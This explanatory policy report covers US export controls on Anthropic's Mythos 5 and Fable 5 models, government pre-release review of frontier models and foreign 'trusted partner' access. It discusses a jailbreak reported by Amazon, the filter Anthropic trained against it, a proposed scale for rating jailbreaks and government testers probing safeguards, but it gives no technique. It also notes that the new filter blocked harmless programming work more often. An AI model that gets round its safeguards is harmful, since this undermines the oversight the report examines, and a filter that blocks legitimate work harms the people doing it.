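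#### Was the order political?

According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order and wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to throw Anthropic out of the building. An unnamed source told Axios that officials also resented Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom they considered a "radical Democrat". Her politics were irrelevant to whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

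Sacks denied that the order was connected to earlier disputes. There is some support for his account, since Commerce withdrew the controls quickly after reaching an agreement with Anthropic, which it had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to punish the company. Hostility toward Anthropic probably didn't cause the order by itself, but it may have made officials less willing to accept the company's assurances that Friday.

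### How Commerce reversed the order

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15, and the two sides stayed in almost daily contact. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer and a co-founder, met Lutnick in person. Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

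#### The letter of June 26

In his second letter, sent to Brown, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide the model to the organizations named in an attachment, Annex A, or to their foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to work with Mythos 5, but it didn't mention Fable 5.

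The effect on four hypothetical users shows how the rules changed:

| Who would use which model? | License needed after June 12? | After June 26? | After June 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian engineer at a US bank on the Annex A list, using Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| A Japanese bank in Tokyo, using Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| An Indian researcher at Anthropic on a temporary visa, using Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
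| The same researcher, using Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

After June 26, access depended more on a user's employer than on the user's nationality. This test was much more practical because Anthropic could check whether an organization was on a list and leave the organization to manage its own staff. The change suggests that the government could have avoided some of the damage by issuing a more careful order two weeks earlier.

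Read literally, the letter allowed Anthropic's foreign researchers to use the version with fewer safeguards but still required a license for Fable 5, the version whose safeguards had caused the dispute.

Releasing Mythos 5 before Fable 5 made some sense, even though Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to organizations that the government had approved, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. A powerful model with known users can be safer than one with stronger safeguards that is open to the public. Lutnick kept the power to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

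#### The letter of June 30

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still arranging their access with the government.

According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to three things:

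- to look for security risks proactively and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Commerce could restore the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, calls this a conditional reprieve and points out that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. A commitment to "work with the government" is also so vague that it is hard for Anthropic to know whether it has kept it.

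Anthropic announced more specific plans the same day, saying it would give the government early access to its most capable new models, quickly report significant jailbreaks, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. The company had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this was not new.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about the fix but right about the drawback, since the new filter interrupted harmless programming work more often. Sacks was right that Anthropic could do something about the jailbreak, but it may not have been able to do so in 90 minutes.

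Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why Fable 5 had to stay offline for more than two weeks. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and the company had an interest in presenting it favorably.

#### A common scale for jailbreaks

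Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

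Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two criteria, because it unlocked a narrow ability that other models already had. It might score higher on the last two, because it was simple. Anthropic stressed how little the technique added, while officials had reason to worry about how easy it was to use. A shared scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but it might have kept that Friday's talks focused on specific technical questions.

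### Critics of the order

Cybersecurity professionals were the first to object. On June 14, more than 80 executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized the letter, which soon had more than 100 signatories, including people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom. They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They also wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models were improving quickly.

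These two arguments conflict, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders can use those and lose little. The experts can answer that the jailbreak exposed only an ordinary ability, while the shutdown also removed the exceptional ones. That answer is convincing for Mythos 5, which some defenders had been using without the usual restrictions, but less so for Fable 5, which already sent high-risk security questions to an older model that stayed online.

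Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received a fair chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 sets for identifying emerging technologies.

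Kessler testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that, in his view, the law didn't require one. This is a reasonable position on section 744.22, which provides for notices to individual companies. It is less convincing for section 4817, whose process would mean little if Commerce could avoid it by sending a letter. At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

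Export law has long covered software and technical information sent electronically, so R Street went too far in objecting that export controls work only where there is something physical to track. R Street's complaint about consistency is stronger, because Commerce acted against one company over an ability that several models had, ten days after the president signed an executive order ruling out mandatory licensing of frontier models. R Street also warned that any future administration could use the same power against a company it disliked, without having to show actual harm.

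Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse. If any jailbreak is enough to justify a recall, no useful frontier model can stay on the market. The government never said it was applying that standard, but it didn't publish a different one.

### The case for the order

The order's defenders can point out that Anthropic afterwards blocked the reported technique, promised to report malicious activity and agreed to work more closely with the government. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, emphasized that this had taken only two weeks. Sacks argued that officials had tried persuasion first, and Michael cited the episode as proof that the administration would act urgently in an emergency.

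If a jailbreak really gives attackers a powerful new weapon, the government can't wait months for a public rulemaking while they use it. On the Friday afternoon, officials had an alarming report from a company that knew Anthropic well, and they couldn't be sure that Anthropic's reassurances were correct. A short pause while both sides checked the report would have been defensible.

This argument became weaker as the shutdown went on. By Monday, Anthropic's engineers were meeting with officials, and dozens of experts had said publicly that other models could do the same work. Fable 5 remained offline for another 15 days. Commerce could also have started with a narrower order, perhaps one that exempted Anthropic's staff and existing Glasswing partners.

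Anthropic doesn't oppose the government's power to block models. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to use it when outside assessments find a model unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In June, Anthropic had no independent assessor to appeal to and no published standard to meet.

### What remains undisclosed

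Several facts that could settle the argument are still not public:

- the full contents of Amazon's report, and what the other companies told officials
- the technical assessment behind the government's decision
- any evidence that a group linked to China had used Mythos
- which changes by Anthropic persuaded Commerce to ease the controls
- the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments

The first two matter most. If the other companies had found more serious jailbreaks, for example, the government's reaction would look much more reasonable.

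No other AI developer is publicly known to have received an "is informed" letter about a model. When Michael defended the use of export controls in October, he mentioned only Anthropic. BIS doesn't publish these letters, so another one could exist. A letter that shut down a popular model would be hard to hide, but one that covered a model still in testing or a single foreign customer might never become known.

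The government may not need to send many more such orders. In July, Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. On June 26, OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners after a request, without any known export order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

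## Government review before release and before sharing abroad

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because officials asked it to, with no known legal order. Licensing is only one of several ways a government can influence who gets a model. Suppose an American developer wants to give a new model to the company that runs Denmark's power grid. In informal consultation, the developer tells officials its plans and listens to their concerns. In voluntary testing, it lets government experts try the model before the Danish company gets it. In recipient selection, officials see the list of proposed users and ask the developer to remove the Danish company. Under a licensing system, the developer would break the law by providing the model without permission.

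Testing a model and choosing its customers require different knowledge. A government laboratory can measure how well a model breaks into computers, but the results are little help in judging whether a Danish company will guard its passwords. A developer may therefore welcome the government's tests and still object when officials choose its customers.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the export order against Anthropic, provides for consultation, testing and joint selection of recipients. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the process. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, and CISA is a civilian agency that helps protect government and private networks.

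The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The order doesn't describe the tests, but one might measure how far a model gets through a simulated break-in without human help. The agencies set a threshold, and the NSA director decides whether a model has reached it and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but doesn't need their agreement. Developers learn the results only "as appropriate".

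If the test were published, hostile governments would learn what the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But because the test is secret, a foreign customer can't know in advance whether the model it plans to depend on will need a review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers don't depend on developers' money, but they work under Pentagon contracts. They would probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

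A developer with a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The original proposal was 90 days, according to the law firm Fenwick's client note *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Fenwick also points out that the public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the total delay can be longer than the review. If a developer hands over a model on September 1 and the government takes all 30 days, the partners get it on October 1. If the partners then use it for three weeks before the general launch, the public gets it on October 22.

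The developer and the government can also choose trusted partners together. In this order, a trusted partner is a recipient that gets early access to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order has no criteria for choosing partners and no method for settling disagreements about them.

Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. This gives developers only limited protection, because the clause covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves every department's existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports. Under section 5, the order also can't be used to enforce any right in court. Commerce could therefore cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the text, and Anthropic couldn't have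 relied on the clause in a lawsuit.

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without using an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. That is probably right, but Commerce claimed that the Export Control Reform Act was such a statute. The clause prevents the order itself from becoming a license, but it doesn't stop officials from using older laws for a similar purpose.

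The Congressional Research Service identifies other weaknesses. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also give foreign spies an attractive target.

### How review has worked in practice

The testing began before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In early May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to government safety reviews of their most powerful models before putting them on sale, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access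 to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). The White House had drafted an order to make such reviews official policy but put it on hold because of internal disagreements, including over how mandatory the program should be.

#### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In a request that went beyond testing, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

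It isn't clear how firm the request was. Lutnick spoke to Altman on June 24 and, according to Axios, wanted to be sure that all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware relays a stronger version, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release it publicly without their approval.

Accounts of the government's role in choosing customers also differ. Altman told employees in a memo that officials would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. That would give officials a veto over each customer, rather than just a chance to comment. OpenAI's public statement said only that the company had told the government which partners were participating. The memo is probably more reliable, because OpenAI had to keep the administration happy in its public statement.

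Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea". The cybersecurity publication teiss reports that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses.

The limited preview lasted 13 days. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, the company announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. A source described this as a green light from the administration, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on July 8. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

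#### Who approves the partners?

On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). According to the report, the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, under an initiative called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

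The report and the reply can both be true if a company can stay out of Gold Eagle but must accept the government's choices once it joins. The White House's earlier denial doesn't contradict the report either, because the denial was about releasing models to the public. If CNBC's sources are right, the Danish grid operator would need two approvals and could apply directly for only one of them.

#### The unpublished framework

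The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline and discussed it with companies at the White House on August 4, but didn't publish the text. Many observers had expected to read it because the order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

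The framework's contents are known only from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, August 4, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

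Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because its safeguards will be close to the ones customers get. But a serious problem found two weeks before launch is expensive to fix, and by then the developer's own staff may have used the model for months. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that earlier proposals often neglected this internal use, which the limits on employees would address only during the review.

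The framework's definition also differs from the order's. The order bases coverage on cyber capabilities alone, while the framework's "national-security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The framework also excludes open models, while the order does not. Nolan points out that this exclusion leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary American process was unlikely to attract Chinese developers anyway, so the exclusion matters more for American companies that publish their weights. Some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

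Companies outside the briefings might have to decide whether to join without having seen the terms, as Semafor observed on the day of the meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

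#### The autumn accord and the newest models

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball writes that the accord focuses on independent audits and stronger internal controls, and concludes that the United States is staying with self-regulation. An audit could give a foreign buyer some outside evidence about a developer's security, but not about whether the US government will allow the sale.

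Anthropic's autumn releases describe its own checks more fully than the government's. The technical report on its 5.1 models describes the company's evaluations before release, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) refers applicants for Mythos 5.2 to the company's own verification programs. Officials probably saw these models in advance, because Anthropic had promised in June to provide early access. It is unclear whether officials also approve the applicants, or whether the NSA has designated any of the models as covered.

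### Has voluntary review become a license?

Critics argue that the voluntary process amounts to licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls it "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and argues that the administration now determines what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had earlier drawn a similar conclusion from the June order.

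The best test of the claim would be how the government treats a developer that refuses the 30-day review. No developer is publicly known to have refused it, so nobody outside the government can be sure what would follow. The only public example of a developer refusing the government is from June, when Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5, which was already on sale, and Commerce responded with an export order within hours. Anthropic had not refused a review, since government testers had examined the model before its launch.

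The evidence from OpenAI is also mixed. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. But Lutnick had shut down Anthropic's main products only 12 days before he called Altman on June 24, and that probably affected Altman's answer.

The government can pressure companies to comply with a request mainly through export law, because Commerce can send another letter like the one in June. It also has influence as a customer. Fenwick notes that the government buys a lot from many of these companies, and the Pentagon had already shown with its supply-chain label that it would use that influence against Anthropic.

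Unlike a general licensing requirement for model releases, export law can't directly forbid a developer to serve Americans in the United States. Anthropic turned its models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably separate Americans from foreigners. A developer that had verified every user's nationality could refuse a request to delay its US launch and risk only its foreign sales. For access from abroad, however, an export letter has almost the same effect as a licensing system, though a court might later find that remote use isn't an export.

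The critics' claim is therefore overstated when applied to testing. Whether it holds for domestic releases depends on how well developers can identify their users. It is largely right about sharing the most capable models abroad, because a developer that wants to give a Mythos-class model to a foreign company has to treat a serious government objection as binding unless it is willing to risk its entire foreign business on a lawsuit.

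Developers would be better off in some ways with a formal licensing system, because applicants would know what to submit and would eventually get a decision they could challenge. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the current arrangement "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, since officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts they now needed.

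The reason for the June order is disputed. Officials publicly cited the jailbreak, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that some people claim Commerce acted because Anthropic had shared a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. If the claim is true, Commerce punished Anthropic for not getting permission that no published rule required, and such unwritten rules can affect foreign partners.

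### The case for a statute

Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model when outside assessors find it unacceptably dangerous. Under such a law, Lutnick would have needed an assessor's finding to keep Fable 5 offline. The assessor could have repeated Amazon's experiment, tried the same tasks on other models and reported within days whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic's own comparison suggests the jailbreak gave them nothing new.

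The law would also need an emergency procedure, because officials who receive an alarming report can't wait for a full assessment. The procedure would allow a suspension that expires after perhaps five days. To extend it, the government would have to produce the assessor's finding.

Amodei has an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic can afford a demanding process more easily than a start-up can, and a government finding that a model is acceptable would help to sell it. But his proposal would also give officials a power they could use against his own company.

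The Center for American Progress wants similar limits. The power to restrict models would be temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure, court challenges and a possible congressional override. Its main worry is political abuse. Under the current secrecy, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while allowing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but no public rule would make either decision public.

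Members of Congress have begun to draft alternatives. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a federal oversight framework under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", as Nolan reports. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks. The NSA could run the classified tests and report the result, while the civilian agency made the decision and published its reasons. Published reasons would be particularly useful to foreign applicants, who have little chance of getting an explanation from an intelligence agency.

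A statute could also regulate companies instead of individual models, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends. For foreign access, this might let a developer with audited security and customer checks add partners in approved countries without asking the government about each one. That would suit an industry that updates its models every few months. But a careful company can still build a model too dangerous to share widely, so the government would also need some power over individual models.

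#### Objections to statutory review

Some critics of the current process don't want it replaced with a better license. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the administration seemed to be heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's policy, according to Nolan. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any White House that vets models can extract concessions from developers because it can hold up their revenue. A statute wouldn't remove this problem, because a developer with the right to sue may still give in if it loses sales every day the case continues.

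Deadlines would help more than courts. If a developer could go ahead after 30 days unless the agency objected in writing, officials couldn't get concessions by doing nothing. They could still threaten to object, but they would have to put their reasons on record.

Stratfor, a geopolitical intelligence firm, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 probably did little damage by itself. Uncertainty is more harmful, because a foreign utility that plans to use a model for years needs to know how a review works and when it will end. American developers might lose fewer customers under a short, predictable process than they do under the present one.

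Developers could also challenge a licensing law under the First Amendment, because a model's answers are mostly text and requiring permission before publishing resembles censorship. A law that based licenses on a model's ability to break into computers would be easier to defend than one that let officials consider the political views expressed in its answers. Congress would need to grant the licensing power explicitly, since American courts are reluctant to read vague language as giving officials authority over a major industry.

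On balance, the case for a narrow statute is strong. The government already has, or at least acts as if it has, the power to stop a foreign release in an emergency. A law that required evidence, a deadline and a hearing would give officials fewer ways to misuse that power while still letting them act quickly.

### What a review of foreign expansion would have to decide

Suppose the NSA has designated the new model as covered, government experts have tested it, and American partners have used it for a month. The developer then asks to give the Danish grid operator access too. Officials will know from the earlier tests what the model can do, but they still have to consider what could go wrong if this recipient has access.

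Officials would want to know who at the company will use the model, how the developer will monitor them, and whether the weights will stay in the United States. Leicht expects security officials to ask whether customers could use an open API for distillation, and whether a paying user will find a jailbreak. He considers both questions fair. They are easier to answer for one known company with 20 approved engineers than for the general public. Officials would also have to weigh the risk of misuse against the risk of leaving flaws in the grid's software for attackers to find.

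The order settles only a few of the procedural questions:

| Question | Answer in Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|
| Who decides whether the model is covered? | The NSA director, using a classified threshold |
| How long can the government have the model first? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Can a foreign company or government be a trusted partner? | Not stated |
| Does adding partners later require another review? | Not stated |
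| Does an updated model need a new review? | Not stated |
| How soon must officials respond to a proposed partner? | No deadline |
| Who decides if the developer and the government disagree? | Not stated |
| Does approval prevent a later export order? | No, because Commerce keeps its existing powers |
| Can a rejected partner appeal? | The order provides no appeal |

The unpublished framework may answer some of these questions. The order's wording leaves unclear whether foreign partners qualify. It doesn't restrict trusted partners to Americans, and a Danish power grid is critical infrastructure in the ordinary sense. But section 2's examples of operators that agencies should help are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of the United States. After the August briefings, Axios still couldn't establish whether foreign governments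 would qualify. Washington also asked to examine new models before British government testers did, which suggests that officials wanted a say in at least some foreign access. It reportedly dropped the request in October.

The gap about later partners could affect more organizations. Anthropic added about 150 members to Project Glasswing two months after the first members started using Mythos Preview. The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to partners, so it doesn't clearly apply to an expansion like that. A developer in the same position today would have to ask officials informally, without being sure it had asked the right ones. Even if the White House clearly approved, the developer couldn't promise the Danish company lasting access, because Commerce could still send a letter the next day.

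## Which countries, companies and people count as trusted

American officials, developers and allied governments all use the phrase "trusted partner", but they apply it to different things. Denmark's grid operator, for example, might still be waiting for a frontier model because it isn't yet a trusted partner. If Washington trusted Denmark as a whole, a careless Danish start-up would qualify along with the grid operator. If it trusted only the grid operator, the security firm that the operator hires would have to apply separately. If it trusted one engineer after a background check, she might later move to a company that nobody has checked. If it trusted a use, such as scanning your own code for flaws, someone would have to confirm that the code belongs to the person scanning it.

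### Five tests of trust

Governments and developers have used or could use at least five tests to decide who counts as trusted: a defense treaty with the United States, membership in a supply-chain pact, a place on a list of named organizations, a person's nationality, and good security. The table applies three of them to hypothetical users.

| Who wants access? | Treaty alliance | US nationality | Security practice |
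|---|---|---|---|
| Danish grid operator with strong security | Admit | Refuse | Admit |
| Swiss bank with strong security | Refuse | Refuse | Admit |
| Polish hospital with weak security | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Canadian engineer at a well-secured US bank | Admit | Refuse | Admit |
| American consultant with an unprotected laptop | Admit | Admit | Refuse |

A treaty alliance is easy to check, and an allied government has a reason to help if someone steals a model on its territory. But a defense treaty doesn't show whether a hospital in that country protects its passwords. Requiring a treaty would also exclude useful partners such as Switzerland and India, which have no defense treaty with the United States but reportedly had organizations in Project Glasswing's June expansion. Nor has the United States consistently favored treaty allies. The country groups of 2025 ranked neutral Ireland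 above Poland, a NATO member, and the order of June 12, 2026 made no exception for any ally.

The supply-chain pact is Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure critical minerals and the other things the AI industry needs. Membership shows that a government is willing to contribute to it. Axios reported that the EU and several European governments signed in late June, while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier models. Joining was not enough to get access. Membership would also be a poor test of security, since a country can supply minerals reliably and still have badly protected power stations.

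The June 12 order used nationality as its test. This is the harshest test for individuals, because a refused applicant can pass it only by changing citizenship or becoming a US permanent resident. A named list, such as Annex A for Mythos 5, is much easier for a developer to apply. However, a list only records decisions that officials have already made by some other test. An organization that isn't on the list can't tell whether it failed that test or officials never considered it. Lists favor organizations that officials already know, which particularly disadvantages foreign ones.

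Security practice is the most relevant test because it assesses how likely an applicant is to lose control of its access. Anthropic sets security requirements for Glasswing partners, and the 2025 rule on model weights set them for data centers. A refused applicant can improve its security and apply again. But organizations with weak security often have the most flaws to find, so the test can turn away those that need help most. A software vendor or security company that uses the model on their behalf may serve them better.

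A security audit also misses the danger that a company with good security may have to hand over what it knows if its government orders it to. The best use of a country test is to identify places where a hostile government has that power. Elsewhere, officials could judge the organization by its security and let it vet its own staff. An alliance would then be a reason to review an application faster, but officials could still approve applicants from non-allied countries, such as the Swiss bank.

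### The G7 talks in Evian

The G7 summit in Evian, France, began on June 15, three days after the order cut off foreign users. Around the opening dinner, a number of delegates raised the idea of "trusted partners" with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, who had signed the order, according to The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three diplomatic sources. Under the proposal, a limited number of partners would be exempt from the ban and get access to American frontier models. The sources didn't identify the government that first proposed it.

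One of them said that the partners could be countries or companies. If France were a partner, a developer could serve any French organization that met the developer's conditions. If the partners were companies instead, the scheme would be a longer Annex A list, and a French hospital would need someone to nominate it.

In their joint statement on June 17, the leaders didn't set up either version. They told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). They also agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, and to use the G7's cyber expert group to share information about frontier models (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026). None of these commitments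 gives anyone a right to use a model.

Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined the leaders on the last day, as did the heads of AI companies from all the other G7 countries and India. Bitter interprets the presence of these other companies as a sign that the other members didn't want to depend on the United States. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the meeting that European access was in both sides' interest. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said. This is a good argument for helping European banks repair their software, because an attack on a bank in Frankfurt could disrupt payments in New York. It is a weaker argument for giving each bank direct access, since many of the repairs could come from the companies that make the software.

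France's president, Emmanuel Macron, expected progress within weeks. The "trusted partners" that Lutnick approved on June 26 were all American institutions, and four days later Commerce lifted the controls, so nobody needed an exemption. In mid-July, Bitter still described a US-led trusted-partner program only as a reported initiative. Lifting the ban helped most foreign users more than the proposed scheme would have, because anyone in a supported country could use Fable 5 again, but it also removed the pressure to write down who would be exempt from a future ban.

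### The EU, ENISA and NATO

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was reportedly on the list for Glasswing's June expansion but had to wait until September for Mythos 5, a delay that the 18 days of export controls only partly explain. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports about five months of talks.

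ENISA was testing Mythos 5 when news of its access came out on September 10 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). About a week earlier, Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, but only to American organizations, so ENISA couldn't use it. If ENISA has to wait three months for each model, it will usually be testing an old one. OpenAI had been quicker to give access, and ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3. Anthropic's verification scheme, which covered Mythos 5.1 by October, may shorten the wait for later versions if European agencies can apply without another political negotiation.

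NATO was reportedly on the Glasswing list too. The dispute over access was still unresolved as the alliance's leaders prepared to meet in Ankara on July 7 and 8. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that President Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because Washington decided which allies could use the most capable models. European governments were demanding access while building their own defense AI. Stanciuc expected the official program to barely mention the subject, leaving the argument to informal conversations.

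The allies had reason to be impatient. US agencies, including the NSA and CISA, had been testing Mythos for cyber defense and digital espionage, and in one government test it found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. At first, only a few other countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber issues, argued that allies can have every capability their adversaries have, provided they move first. On this view, a slow review is itself a security risk, because the flaws in an Estonian network remain there during the review.

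A defense treaty was not enough to make a country trusted, as the allies' arguments in Ankara showed. The treaty gave them a place to raise the matter, but Washington and the developers still made the decision. Being on a list didn't guarantee quick access either, as ENISA had found.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain had a better claim to trust than most allies because its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested American models for years. The government set up AISI in November 2023, and it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers voluntarily let it test models before release. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. The researchers looked for ways around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed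 its defenses in response, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

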